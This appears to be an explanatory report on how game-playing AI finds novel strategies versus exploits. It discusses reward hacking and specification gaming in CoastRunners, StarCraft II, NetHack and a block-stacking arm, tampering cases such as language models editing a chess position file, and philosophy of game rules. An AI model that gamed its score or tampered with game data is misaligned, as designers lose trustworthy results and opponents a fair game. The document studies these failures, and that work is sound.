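# Novel strategies and exploits in game-playing AI

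## The rules, the program and the score

Game-playing AI is software that chooses moves in board games such as chess and Go, card games such as poker, or video games. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1950s, and their work has produced some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence. The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind these programs, that some commentators found AlphaGo's more surprising moves beautiful and creative.

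Some surprising results come from strategies that strong players had missed or dismissed, such as Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. In other cases, the system has won through a software bug or accumulated points in a way that has little to do with playing well. In one experiment, language models playing chess altered the file that held the position. Telling these cases apart requires some care about what "the game" means, because the term covers several things that usually coincide but occasionally differ.

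### Chess with and without a computer

Two people can play chess without a computer, but they need the rules. The rules are what players must and may do, as stated or accepted by the people who play the game. They determine how a bishop moves, when a king may castle and what counts as checkmate. They are centuries older than any computer, and players who disagree about them ask an arbiter or look in a rulebook. Chess players also share an understanding that the aim is to checkmate the other king.

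When a game is played on a computer, a program stores the position, accepts inputs and computes what follows. Programmers have to make choices when they translate the rules into code. In chess, for instance, the program needs to record more than where the pieces are, because whether White may still castle depends on whether the king or the rook has moved, and a draw by repetition depends on earlier positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's input included the locations of the pieces, the castling rights, a count of repetitions and a count of moves without progress.

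Silver and colleagues also had the program stop any game that ran past a maximum number of steps and record it as a draw, a rule that chess does not have. This is a sensible way to keep training games from dragging on, but it changes the incentives slightly, since a player with a lost position would do better to stall until the cut-off than to be checkmated. Silver and colleagues do not describe AlphaZero doing this.

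The score, also called the reward, is the number that developers train or tell a system to raise. AlphaZero's score in chess was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which matches the aim of the game about as closely as a number can. A developer could have chosen something else, such as the value of the pieces captured. In a video game, the obvious choice is the points total on the screen. Whether that total matches the aim depends on how the game's designers awarded points.

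### How a system learns to play

Researchers use the same terms to describe games as different as chess and a racing game. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a position in chess. An action is something the player can do, such as a chess move. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and the reward is the number the player receives for that step. A policy is the player's way of choosing actions. For every state, it gives either an action or a probability for each available action.

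Plaat writes this arrangement, called a Markov decision process, as five symbols: (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and R gives the reward for that step. Gamma (γ) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. In chess, a move leads to exactly one new position, so P is 1 for that position. Gamma is also 1, because a win on move 80 is worth as much as a win on move 20. In games with dice or shuffled cards, such as backgammon and poker, the same move can lead to different states, each with a probability below 1.

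None of the five symbols stands for the rules as players understand them. The rules enter the description only through the program, which determines the states, the available actions and where those actions lead. If the programmer made a mistake, it is part of P, just as the way a knight moves is.

The chapter *Reinforcement learning* in the textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* treats chess as partly random, because an opponent does not always answer the same position with the same move, whereas Plaat treats it as fully determined. The two accounts are compatible because the chapter counts the opponent as part of the environment, meaning everything outside the player, while Plaat describes only what a move does to the board. Under the chapter's definition, an opponent's bad habit is one more regularity in the environment for the player to learn.

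Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect more reward. This is hard in a game like chess because the reward arrives only at the end, when the decisive move may have come thirty moves earlier, and the learner has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit. It also has to divide its time between what has worked so far and what it has not yet tried. One simple method is to play the move with the best record nine times in ten and a random other move the tenth time. Without some experimenting, a system would never leave the first passable strategy it found.

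Search means looking ahead through a game tree, which branches into the possible moves from a position, the replies to them, and so on. A program that could reach every end of the tree could work backwards from the results to find the value of the starting position, taking the best value where it is to move and the worst where its opponent is. The tree of chess is far too big for that, so programs such as Deep Blue stop partway and use an evaluation function to score how good each position looks. A later method, Monte Carlo tree search, samples lines of play and deliberately leaves many moves out. Plaat, who began his career with the older approach, recalls that this upset his field's assumptions but worked much better in Go.

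In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero with random settings and used search to choose the moves for both sides. After each game, they adjusted the system's neural network so that its predictions moved closer to the actual result and its move preferences moved closer to the moves that search had favoured. The adjusted network then played the next games. Training in chess took about nine hours and 44 million games. It used no human games, so human ideas about how to play influenced the system only where somebody had built them into the program or the score.

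### Five kinds of surprising win

The following cases are invented. In each, developers train a system to play chess on a club's own server and get a result they did not expect.

In the first case, the system gives up a rook for a pawn in an opening that every manual says loses for the side that plays it. The club's strongest players study the game for a week and cannot find a refutation. The system has found a novel strategy, meaning play within the rules that serves the aim of the game and that experts did not know or had rejected.

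Suppose the developers had tried to speed up training by awarding points for captures, one for a pawn and nine for a queen. The system reaches a winning position, but instead of giving checkmate, it lets the opponent's pawns reach the far end of the board and become queens, then captures the queens. Every move is legal and the score is a record, but checkmate is no nearer. This is a score exploit, which is play within the rules that raises the score without advancing the aim of the game.

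A program exploit depends on a fault in the software, which players call a glitch. For example, a programmer might forget to cancel the right to castle when the opponent captures the rook in the corner. The system could then castle with the missing rook, and the server would put a new one on the board. The system would gain a rook just by entering a move as any player would.

Tampering is reading or changing the data behind the game instead of making moves in it. If the system can run commands on the club's server, it can open the file that stores the position and delete the enemy queen, or read the opponent's analysis from memory.

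The last case is an opponent weakness, a flaw in one particular player that can be exploited with legal moves and that a sound player would not have. One rival program on the server pushes the pawns in front of its own king whenever a knight lands on the edge of the board. The system learns to put a knight there at once and wins every game against that program, although the same move wastes time against anyone else.

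A system's available actions limit which of these wins it can achieve. AlphaZero's network assigned probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the system could choose only legal ones. A chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) built this way cannot tamper with anything, because none of its outputs opens a file or stops a process. An agent that can type instructions to the computer through a command line has many more actions available, including editing the stored position.

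However, restricting an engine to legal moves does not protect against the other kinds. A score that rewards captures will mislead an engine of either sort. The filter also relies on the program's definition of a legal move, so if the code wrongly permits castling with a missing rook, the filter will allow it.

These five labels describe how a win came about but do not determine whether it is legitimate. The club might forbid the rook sacrifice because it makes games dull, and it might keep the phantom rook as a house rule because members like it. Chess players do not normally object to something like the knight trick used to beat the rival program, though they may think less of the victory. The organisers might even ask for tampering, if the event were a test of the server's security.

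### Where reward hacking begins

AI researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for obtaining a score in a way its designers did not intend. The terms cover three of the behaviors in this report: score exploits, program exploits and tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, sixteen of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. Such a collection is good evidence that these surprises happen across many sorts of system, but it can't show how often they happen, because people remember and submit the striking cases.

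Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent does something that is valid under the scoring but misses the goal behind it, like the queen farmer at the chess club. In the second, the environment has too few constraints. The reward may be reasonable, but the agent uses a glitch, an omission or an unplanned interaction to avoid the challenge, as with the phantom rook. Designers generally fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a loose environment by fixing bugs or enforcing limits they had left unstated.

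Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the categories is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the limits of the environment define the task together. One of their cases, a simulated game of hide-and-seek, shows this. The playground originally had no edges, and the hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fenced in the playground and added a penalty for straying outside it. Dharna and colleagues say the case could easily have gone in the other category, but they file it under the environment because the repair changed both the environment and the reward.

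The other case comes from a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Agents that were supposed to learn to fight instead learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their troops. The game's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over the fighting, and the agents' rewards went up. The researchers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had punished the agents for leaving.

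So the category can depend on the repair. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what to fix, but it makes the categories a poor guide to what the agent did, since the behaviour was the same whichever repair the researchers chose. Sorting wins by how the agent achieved them avoids this problem but still leaves some cases ambiguous. The hiders who ran away forever did not rely on a miscalculation, because the program ran as written, and no one had stated a rule against leaving. Yet most people who have played hide-and-seek would say that running away forever is not part of the game. One could call the hiders' escape either a novel strategy in a game without boundaries or a program exploit that depended on a missing boundary.

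The designers' intentions do not settle whether a surprising win is a good strategy or an exploit. DeepMind intended AlphaGo to win at Go by whatever good moves it could find, but nobody there intended Move 37 itself. The hide-and-seek researchers likewise wanted their agents to invent tactics that nobody had taught them. Go players came to accept Move 37 as a reasonable move, while the hide-and-seek researchers fenced in their playground to stop the hiders running away. Some people would judge such wins by what the program allows, others by what the players accept or what the game is for.

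## Are the rules what the program allows or what the players accept?

People who judge a win by what the program allows count both the phantom rook and the hiders who ran off behind their wall as part of the game, because the player used the ordinary controls and the program accepted the inputs. Those who judge by what players accept disagree. They see a program as somebody's attempt to copy the rules, and the copy can contain mistakes.

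### Tape on the floor and walls at an airport

*Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games* (DeLeon, 2013) describes two races. In one, a runner wins a prize for reaching the far corner of a maze, marked in tape on the floor, within 45 seconds without crossing or moving the tape. The runner could step over the tape and take the prize. The game works only because the runner knows the rule, watches for the tape and chooses to respect it. A referee can help, but referees make timing mistakes and sometimes take bribes.

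The other race is through an airport to catch a plane that is about to leave. Walls and slow travellers take the place of the tape, and the plane's departure takes the place of the stopwatch. Nobody has to tell the runner not to go through walls. The airport also has some rules that can be broken, such as not jumping over the gates, but a runner who breaks them and gets aboard has still caught the plane, even if the police arrest the runner when it lands.

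DeLeon thinks that playing a computer game is more like running through the airport. Chess players respect the edge of the board, but Pac-Man players stay within the walls of the maze because the joystick gives them no way through. His table compares computer-game rules with laws of nature, and the rules of sports, board games and card games with the laws of a society. He lists four features of a society's laws: people have to learn them and consciously obey them, people can break them by accident or on purpose, they have to be simple enough for a human observer to spot a violation, and the people who live under them know them well enough to write most of them down. According to DeLeon, neither gravity nor the rules inside a computer game have any of these features. Most Pac-Man players could not state the rules that steer the ghosts, but they can still play.

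If this is right, a player can learn a computer game by trying things, with no risk of breaking a rule. DeLeon compares it to a blacksmith's puzzle of two twisted nails, where any way of separating them is a solution, short of using a hacksaw. This describes a reinforcement learner fairly well, since it learns by trying things without reading any written rules.

But DeLeon thinks the claim applies mainly to games that run in real time and simulate movement through continuous space. Computer versions of card games and chess imitate rules that people could enforce themselves at a table, so the comparison with physics reveals much less about them.

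### Glitches as physics

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible and post their times on public leaderboards. Many records depend on glitches, such as slipping through a wall or using a "wrong warp" to jump to a much later part of the game. Many outsiders consider this cheating.

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, defends speedrunners against critics who complain that they walk through walls the programmers coded to be impassable. Following the speedrunning scholar Rainforest Scully-Blaker, he replies that if a character can pass through a wall, then the code makes that wall passable, whatever the programmers had in mind. On this account, the code is the physics of speedrunning rather than its rulebook, because it determines what is possible and forbids nothing. The programmers' intentions do not bind the runner, any more than a novelist's intentions bind a reader who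 starts with the last chapter.

Hemmingsen compares glitches to the Fosbury Flop, the high-jumping technique that Dick Fosbury invented. Fosbury used the laws of physics in a way that had not occurred to earlier jumpers, without changing the bar or the rules. Because his technique was better, jumpers who wanted to compete had to adopt it.

The Flop improved results modestly, while a glitch can let a player skip most of a game. James Newman, who writes about video games, compares some glitches to finding a short cut and missing half the race. Hemmingsen answers that glitches have larger effects because game physics is much looser than real physics. A rugby player, for example, can't learn to walk through an opponent. Programmers write code that is good enough for players who behave as expected, and the results can be extreme when players do something else.

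This explains why glitches are so powerful, but it doesn't fully answer Newman. A marathon runner who takes a short cut obeys the laws of physics too, but is still cheating because the organisers marked out a course. Whether a glitch is more like the Flop or the short cut depends on whether anyone has set rules beyond those in the code.

Speedrunners mark out courses by defining categories. In "Any%", a runner has to reach the ending by the shortest available means, while "100%" typically requires collecting every optional item first. Runners also separate glitched categories from "glitchless" ones. Hemmingsen notes that the name "glitchless" is misleading, because these categories usually exclude only selected glitches, to preserve parts of the game that runners enjoy. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, runners found a glitch that skips straight to the closing credits, and the Any% record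 fell from about 53 minutes to 12. They kept the glitched times and opened another category that excludes the glitch. Hemmingsen likens this to swimming, where the front crawl took over freestyle events and breaststroke got its own event.

### What speedrunners still forbid

Speedrunners accept exploits of the program but reject tampering. A runner may pass through a wall by pressing buttons, but not by typing a command that changes the game. Runners also may not alter the game's code, use a controller that presses buttons automatically, watch the contents of the console's memory during play, or edit together the best parts of several attempts. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, they may not lift one side of the cartridge in its slot, which can make the hero glitch in useful ways.

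DeLeon arrives at a similar list by asking which rules a computer-game player can still break. He finds five: players should use the standard controls, leave the hardware alone, make their own moves, not disturb opponents outside the game, and play the game as its developer released it, without editing its files. The third rule forbids handing the controls to another person or a bot, so by DeLeon's list anyone who secretly enters an AI system in a human tournament has cheated, regardless of how the system plays.

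The program enforces none of this. It runs in much the same way whether a thumb or a device presses the button. The claim that everything players can do with ordinary inputs is part of the game therefore depends on a rule about inputs that comes from the players.

Hemmingsen faces this issue in an objection from the philosopher Jason Holt, who argues that a game needs rules a player could break, and nobody can break the laws of physics. If the code is physics, speedrunning may not be a game. Hemmingsen replies that the restrictions on how runners reach the virtual world function as rules do in sport. Runners could see the ending soonest by editing the game to load it immediately, but they agree to use a controller, which is far less efficient. This seems to me a good defence of speedrunning as a game, but it relies on an agreement among players.

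Cheat codes are harder to explain. These are secret inputs that developers build into a game, for instance to skip levels or restore health. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, a player can dial a number on the character's phone to get full health, armour and ammunition. The input is ordinary and the program is unaltered, yet speedrunners forbid the code in every category. *Ocarina of Time* runners are allowed to use a glitch that makes the hero practically invincible. Hemmingsen argues that runners value outwitting the designers, and the designers provide cheat codes deliberately. He may be right about the motive, but the program permits both the cheat code and the glitch, so nobody could work out this distinction from the program alone.

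Competitive players tend to be less fond of extra rules. David Sirlin, a game designer and tournament *Street Fighter* player, gives the best-known statement of their attitude in his book *Playing to Win*. He criticises players who repeatedly lose to the same throw and then call it "cheap". He thinks they are following private rules that their opponents never agreed to, and would do better to learn a defence. But he accepts banning something the program allows if organisers can define the ban clearly and enforce it, and if the game would otherwise be reduced to a single tactic. He mainly places the burden of proof on those who want a ban. In his view, a move is legitimate until the competitive community decides against it, and one player's annoyance is not enough.

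DeLeon points out that such bans are rules in the old-fashioned sense. Friends who agree not to use a certain weapon each have to remember the agreement and could break it, whereas they don't have to remember anything if they switch the weapon off in the game's menu.

### Suits on what it takes to play

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave the classic account of rules as something players accept. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* breaks Suits's definition of playing a game into three parts. First, a player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole. Second, the player uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Golfers, for example, have to hit the ball with a club instead of carrying it to the hole. Third, the player accepts these rules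 just because they make the activity possible. Suits summarises playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits calls the goal "prelusory", meaning prior to play, because someone could describe it without mentioning the game. He calls the rules constitutive because they make the activity what it is. Nobody would hit a golf ball across a field with a club if getting it into the hole were all that mattered. He calls the player's acceptance of the rules the "lusory attitude". On this account, DeLeon's tape maze is a typical game, and a program that blocks illegal moves just saves people from having to remember the rules.

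Chess seems to be a counterexample, since nobody can describe checkmate without mentioning the rules of chess. Suits replied that the rules both describe certain positions, including checkmate, and prescribe how players may reach them. A person could trap the enemy king by sliding a knight along a diagonal. The position would fit the description of checkmate, but the person would not have won, because knights may not move that way.

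Suits concluded from this that someone who deliberately breaks a constitutive rule is no longer playing the game, and so cannot win it. Philosophers of sport call this the logical incompatibility thesis. In chess, moving a bishop like a rook breaks a constitutive rule, while playing a bad opening does not. The thesis would imply that the player who knowingly used the phantom rook did not win at chess, because the game stopped being chess at that move.

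Obeying the rules is not enough either. Suits describes a trifler, who makes only legal moves but is not trying to win. The queen farmer at the invented chess club puts off checkmate to capture more queens, so it fits this description well, although Suits was thinking of people.

### Fouls, prices and prohibitions

Suits's thesis is hard to reconcile with how people play sports. Near the end of a basketball game, a team that is behind often breaks the rules by fouling on purpose to stop the clock. If Suits is right, those players have stopped playing basketball, but players and spectators alike think they are still playing.

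García-Carpintero's *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds* gives the example of Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher. Perry is widely thought to have thrown illegal spitballs, pitches with a foreign substance on the ball, throughout his career. The thesis implies that he never pitched in those games and that his teammates were not playing baseball either.

One way to save part of the thesis is to apply it to only a few rules. Kaluziński (2018), in *What Does It Mean That Constitutive Rules Are in Force?*, argues that a player must know the game and intend to follow a small "hard core" of its rules. For the rest, the player need only ask what an unemotional, well-informed referee would decide and accept that decision. A basketball player who fouls on purpose and then submits to the free throws meets this condition. García-Carpintero doubts that any rule belongs in the core. Diego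 Maradona scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup and the match continued, even though the ban on handling the ball looks central to football.

Eylon (2019), in *All Constitutive Rules are Created Equal*, accepts Kaluziński's general framework but rejects the division into core and other rules, because the other rules also help constitute the game. Eylon proposes to distinguish prohibitions from prices, and argues that this makes the ideal referee unnecessary. A parking fine and a parking fee may be the same amount, but a driver who pays the fee has done nothing wrong. Similarly, if free throws are the price of stopping the clock, a team may foul to stop it, but if they are a punishment, the team has still done something it should not have done, even after the opponent takes the throws.

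Philosophers still disagree about which description fits. In *Why Break the Rules*, Imbrišević opposes several recent defences of strategic fouling, including one by Eylon and Horowitz, and complains that the defenders ignore how the practice arose.

Programmers of computer games can make an action impossible, or they can attach a consequence to it. In some hockey video games, as DeLeon notes, a player who is too aggressive ends up in the penalty box. If a program permits an action but subtracts points for it, a learning system will take the action whenever the expected reward is still higher after the penalty, even if the designers meant to prohibit it.

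García-Carpintero keeps the idea that rules depend on acceptance but rejects the claim that rule-breakers are not playing. For him, constitutive rules set out what players must do, and a player is someone committed to answering to them. Players can have this commitment and still cheat, commit tactical fouls or forget how the knight moves. Someone who wanders onto a football pitch with a racquet and ignores everybody's objections lacks it, and so is not playing football. I find this more convincing than Suits's version because it allows a foul to break the rules and still be part of the game. It also means that a program exploit could be an illegal move within a game of chess without ending the game.

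### The phantom rook again

The rules of chess are older than any chess program, so the phantom rook is a difficult case for people who treat the program as final. Their best reply, which may be true at some clubs, is that members who log on to the club server agree to play whatever it runs. Reiland observes that the word "game" can mean a fixed set of rules, in which case chess with en passant (a special pawn capture) and chess without it are different games. But people usually mean a social practice that survives such changes. If the members all know about the phantom rook and keep playing, they have adopted a variant of chess. They have made no such agreement if only one player knows about it, and the opponent has then lost to a move she had no reason to expect.

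Letting the program define the game also creates a problem. If legal chess were whatever the server accepts, the server could not contain a bug, and a programmer who corrected the castling code would be changing the rules of chess. García-Carpintero makes a similar point that if a move were illegal only when a referee said so, referees could not make mistakes and would have no need for video replays.

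Chess organisations sometimes let an illegal move stand, which people who rely on acceptance also have to explain. García-Carpintero quotes an American rule under which an illegal move stands and the game continues if the move happened before each player's last ten moves. Under the international rules, players who discover that they have set up the board the wrong way round transfer the position to a correctly placed board and go on. Suits's thesis cannot easily account for these rules, even if it concerns only deliberate violations, because under them the game still counts as chess despite the irregularity. They fit García-Carpintero's version better, because the players had accepted a procedure for dealing with the mistake, so the game was chess even though the move was illegal.

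The club could adopt a similar procedure for its server, perhaps letting old results stand and correcting the code before the next round. Letting the results stand would not make the phantom rook legal in the games already played.

### An arcade game with no rulebook

Pac-Man is different because the program does not copy an older game. A cabinet may carry a few lines of instructions, but nobody had written a rule about walking through walls before the program existed. Suppose a learning system finds a series of joystick movements that takes Pac-Man through a wall. Someone who thinks that rules depend on acceptance has to say which rule the system broke. There is no obvious candidate, because players never thought Pac-Man could enter the walls and so never agreed to keep him out.

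The program's defenders have their strongest case on this question. DeLeon's one central rule for computer games is that players should rely on the controller, and this system did. The objection that players had tacitly agreed to treat walls as solid is weak, because people can attribute almost anything to a tacit agreement after the fact. It would also make every surprising strategy suspect, including the useful ones, since players by definition did not expect them.

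The situation changes when other people have a stake in the result. Horn argues in *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* that cheating means gaining an unfair advantage over someone. On this view, a person who plays Ms. Pac-Man alone cannot cheat, whatever she does to the machine, unless she is competing for a high score on it. Horn also quotes the philosopher A. J. Kreider, who describes cheating as breaking "a covenant with the other players". Some philosophers disagree about solitary play. S. K. Wertz thinks people can cheat themselves of the skill and pride that the rules would have given them, but Horn replies that they have just switched to a different game.

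According to Horn, using the glitch in the wall is harmless in private, but whether it is fair in a high-score contest is an open question. It might be fair if every contestant knew about the glitch and could use it, but unfair if one contestant kept it secret. The contestants may not have settled this the first time it happens, because they had no reason to discuss it. Researchers who compare AI systems by their scores on old Atari games face the same question when a system benefits from a bug, as one did in the arcade game Q*bert.

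Old arcade games thus have fewer rules outside the code than chess does, but people need some once they start comparing results. Where nobody has agreed on other rules, it is sensible to treat whatever the program allows as the rules. This is much less persuasive for chess, because players had already agreed on many rules before the programmer started work.

### Can a machine play, or cheat?

A chess engine does not accept rules the way a golfer does. AlphaZero could only make legal moves, so it could not have moved a bishop like a rook even to win the game. Chess is like the tape maze for people, but for AlphaZero it was like DeLeon's airport. By Suits's definition, AlphaZero was not playing chess, because nothing in it met the third condition.

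Reiland thinks the third condition is too strict. In the television series *Squid Game*, the organisers make people in debt play children's games and shoot the losers. The contestants are clearly playing these games, but not voluntarily. Reiland concludes that somebody has to put the rules in force for the game to be possible, but it need not be the player. He thinks a closed-book exam works the same way, since the teacher imposes the restrictions.

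This might let an engine count as a player, with its developers or the tournament organisers putting the rules in force for it. Reiland does not go that far, and his contestants, unlike an engine, understand what the rules require and know what will happen if they break them. García-Carpintero would probably object, since he thinks playing requires an intentional commitment to answer to the rules, and he excludes people who act under duress.

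The game designer Frank Lantz went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that no existing AI can play a game. His central example is a card that lists the best move for every hand in blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card is a strategy the person uses, not a player. Lantz does not count the dealer as a player either, because she has to follow a fixed procedure, and the players can stop the game and complain if she departs from it. He does count the casino, because it chooses to offer blackjack, notices whether it is winning, and can change its approach or stop. Lantz groups AlphaGo with the card, as a very complex strategy that has no view of the game from outside.

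Lantz supports this by pointing out that amateurs can beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, by repeating one odd trick. The program keeps losing in the same way and does not adapt. Its developers notice the losses, care about them, and change the program, which Lantz says is what playing a game looks like.

A friend of Lantz's replied that this is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The friend is right if the question is who chooses better chess moves. But Lantz is asking who can respond to winning or losing, and his evidence on that is less decisive than it looks because it concerns a finished program whose settings no longer change. During training, AlphaZero's results did change how it played later, so the training process meets part of the standard he applies to the casino, although AlphaZero did not choose chess and could not give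 it up.

Lantz's standard is also quite different from Suits's. Lantz says that small children who barely understand the rules are playing, and so is a dog that fetches a stick, though neither accepts rules for the sake of the activity in the way Suits describes. By Lantz's standard, a system may not need to understand the rules to play, but it would need to care how the game turns out.

If Kreider is right that a cheat breaks a covenant, an engine that never agreed to one can play chess but cannot cheat, even when it castles with the phantom rook. It can still make an illegal move, because the rules of chess apply to the game and the opponent relies on them. Organisers can therefore cancel the result without deciding what, if anything, the engine understood. To assign blame, they can ask whether the people who entered the engine knew about the fault, since those people did agree to the rules.

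## The view that a win must serve the purpose of the game

The queen farmer at the invented chess club has done nothing wrong on either of the first two accounts. The server accepts its moves, and no rule of chess requires a player to give checkmate promptly. Members who complain that it isn't really playing chess are appealing to the purpose of the game or the training task. On this third view, legal play can still be an exploit if it defeats that purpose.

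### From conventions to purposes

Philosophers of sport came to this view by considering unwritten rules. In 1981, Fred D'Agostino argued that every game has an "ethos", a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how players apply the rules in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) gives the example of footballers who kick the ball out of play when somebody needs medical attention. No written rule requires this, but players blame anyone who plays on. Amateurs often ignore the offside rule in casual games and are still playing football, although the rule matters a great deal in a World Cup final.

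D'Agostino's ethos consists of the conventions players happen to agree on, which is not quite the same as a purpose. If players shared a bad convention, such as spitting at their opponents, it would belong to the ethos as much as any other. Conventions are also little help with a new trick, because players have had no chance to form one about it.

Robert Simon and John Russell therefore looked for principles behind the rules and conventions. Russell argues that officials should interpret rules to protect the skills a sport exists to test. His example is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Louisville's Reddy Mack crossed home plate to score, then got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher while a teammate ran home behind him. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being one when he scored. The umpire called the teammate out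 anyway, and the rule-makers later closed this gap in the rules.

Mack's obstruction was legal and effective, and the rule-makers had probably never imagined it, so it closely resembles the surprising wins of game-playing programs. The umpire could defend his decision by pointing out that baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, but not wrestling, and few people would disagree. However, William Morgan, another philosopher of sport, complains that such principles are usually too vague to guide a decision. In a harder case, knowing that chess tests calculation doesn't settle whether an opening that leads to dull draws is a fair use of calculation.

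### The outcome the designers intended

AI researchers usually judge the purpose of a task by what the people who set it intended. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as literally written but does not achieve the outcome its designers intended. It compares this to a student copying another student's homework to get the right answers.

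In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

Krakovna and colleagues think there are two reasonable ways to judge such behaviour. Someone testing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can achieve the objective it is given. Researchers who use Atari games for this purpose need not care whether the agent used a loophole, and may even take the loophole as a sign of ingenuity. Someone who wants the blocks stacked will see the same behaviour as a failure, though the fault is in the task description and not the algorithm. The two can agree on everything the arm did and still judge it differently, because they are evaluating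 different things.

According to the post, better algorithms can also make the problem worse because they are more likely to find and use intricate loopholes. A weak algorithm may never find them and so end up doing roughly what its designers wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. An agent's ingenuity produces something desirable if the specification is right and specification gaming if it is wrong. They admit they have no "objective way to distinguish between them".

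### Three games with misleading scores

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in a game. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

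The boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without finishing the race, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The second case comes from the small StarCraft II battles described earlier. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the overall goal of these battles is the highest possible win rate. By default, though, agents receive points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for winning. The designers also provided a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but most of the battles are too hard for agents to learn from that reward alone.

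Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that absorb damage and slowly recover. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed. The agents waited for the shields to recover and then shot the units again, collecting points for the same shields each time.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour in another group's training runs. The agents controlled three Stalkers, which can shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close quarters. A good plan is to shoot while the Zealots are far away and flee when they approach. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. Later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The agents weren't just too weak to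 win, since they had been winning before they found a behaviour that gave more reward.

The third case is NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", the player has to descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's own score, which grows as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of going deeper.

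*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own report, analyses the finalists' games and describes the "intentional restriction" of agents to the top levels. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs that did not learn at all. So in at least some cases, the people who built the agents decided that they should camp, rather than the agents learning to do so.

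The teams had sensible reasons for this. The organisers made every entry play a rotating cast of characters, some weak, and compared entries mainly by their median score. A team could therefore gain more by keeping a weak Tourist or Healer alive than by helping a strong Valkyrie go deeper. Staying near the surface protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also contributed to the large number that starved, because characters that do not explore run out of food.

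Hambro and colleagues had put the purpose of the game first. They ranked entries by the number of ascensions and used the median score only to break ties. But no entry came close to ascending, so all of them tied at zero and the median score decided the competition. The winner's median was 5,300, while human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million, so a high score generally does indicate good play. Yet some experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible, for the challenge. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which still trains agents on the NetHack score, also reports a separate measure of progress that other researchers derived from records of human games.

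### Why going in circles can pay

A small calculation shows how a loop can be worth more than finishing. The numbers are invented except for the discount factor, gamma, which is 0.99 per step, as in the training runs with the Stalkers. A point received *n* steps later is therefore worth 0.99ⁿ points now.

Suppose a boat can reach the finish at step 50 and receive 30 points, after which the game ends. This is worth

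30 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 30 × 0.605 ≈ 18.2.

Alternatively, the boat can circle in a lagoon and collect 3 points every 10 steps for ever. Each lap is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, times as much as the lap before, so the total is

3 × 0.99¹⁰ + 3 × 0.99²⁰ + 3 × 0.99³⁰ + … = 3 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28.4.

Looping scores much higher than finishing, even though a single lap earns only a tenth as many points. The designers would have to raise the reward for finishing to about 47 points to make the boat go straight to the finish.

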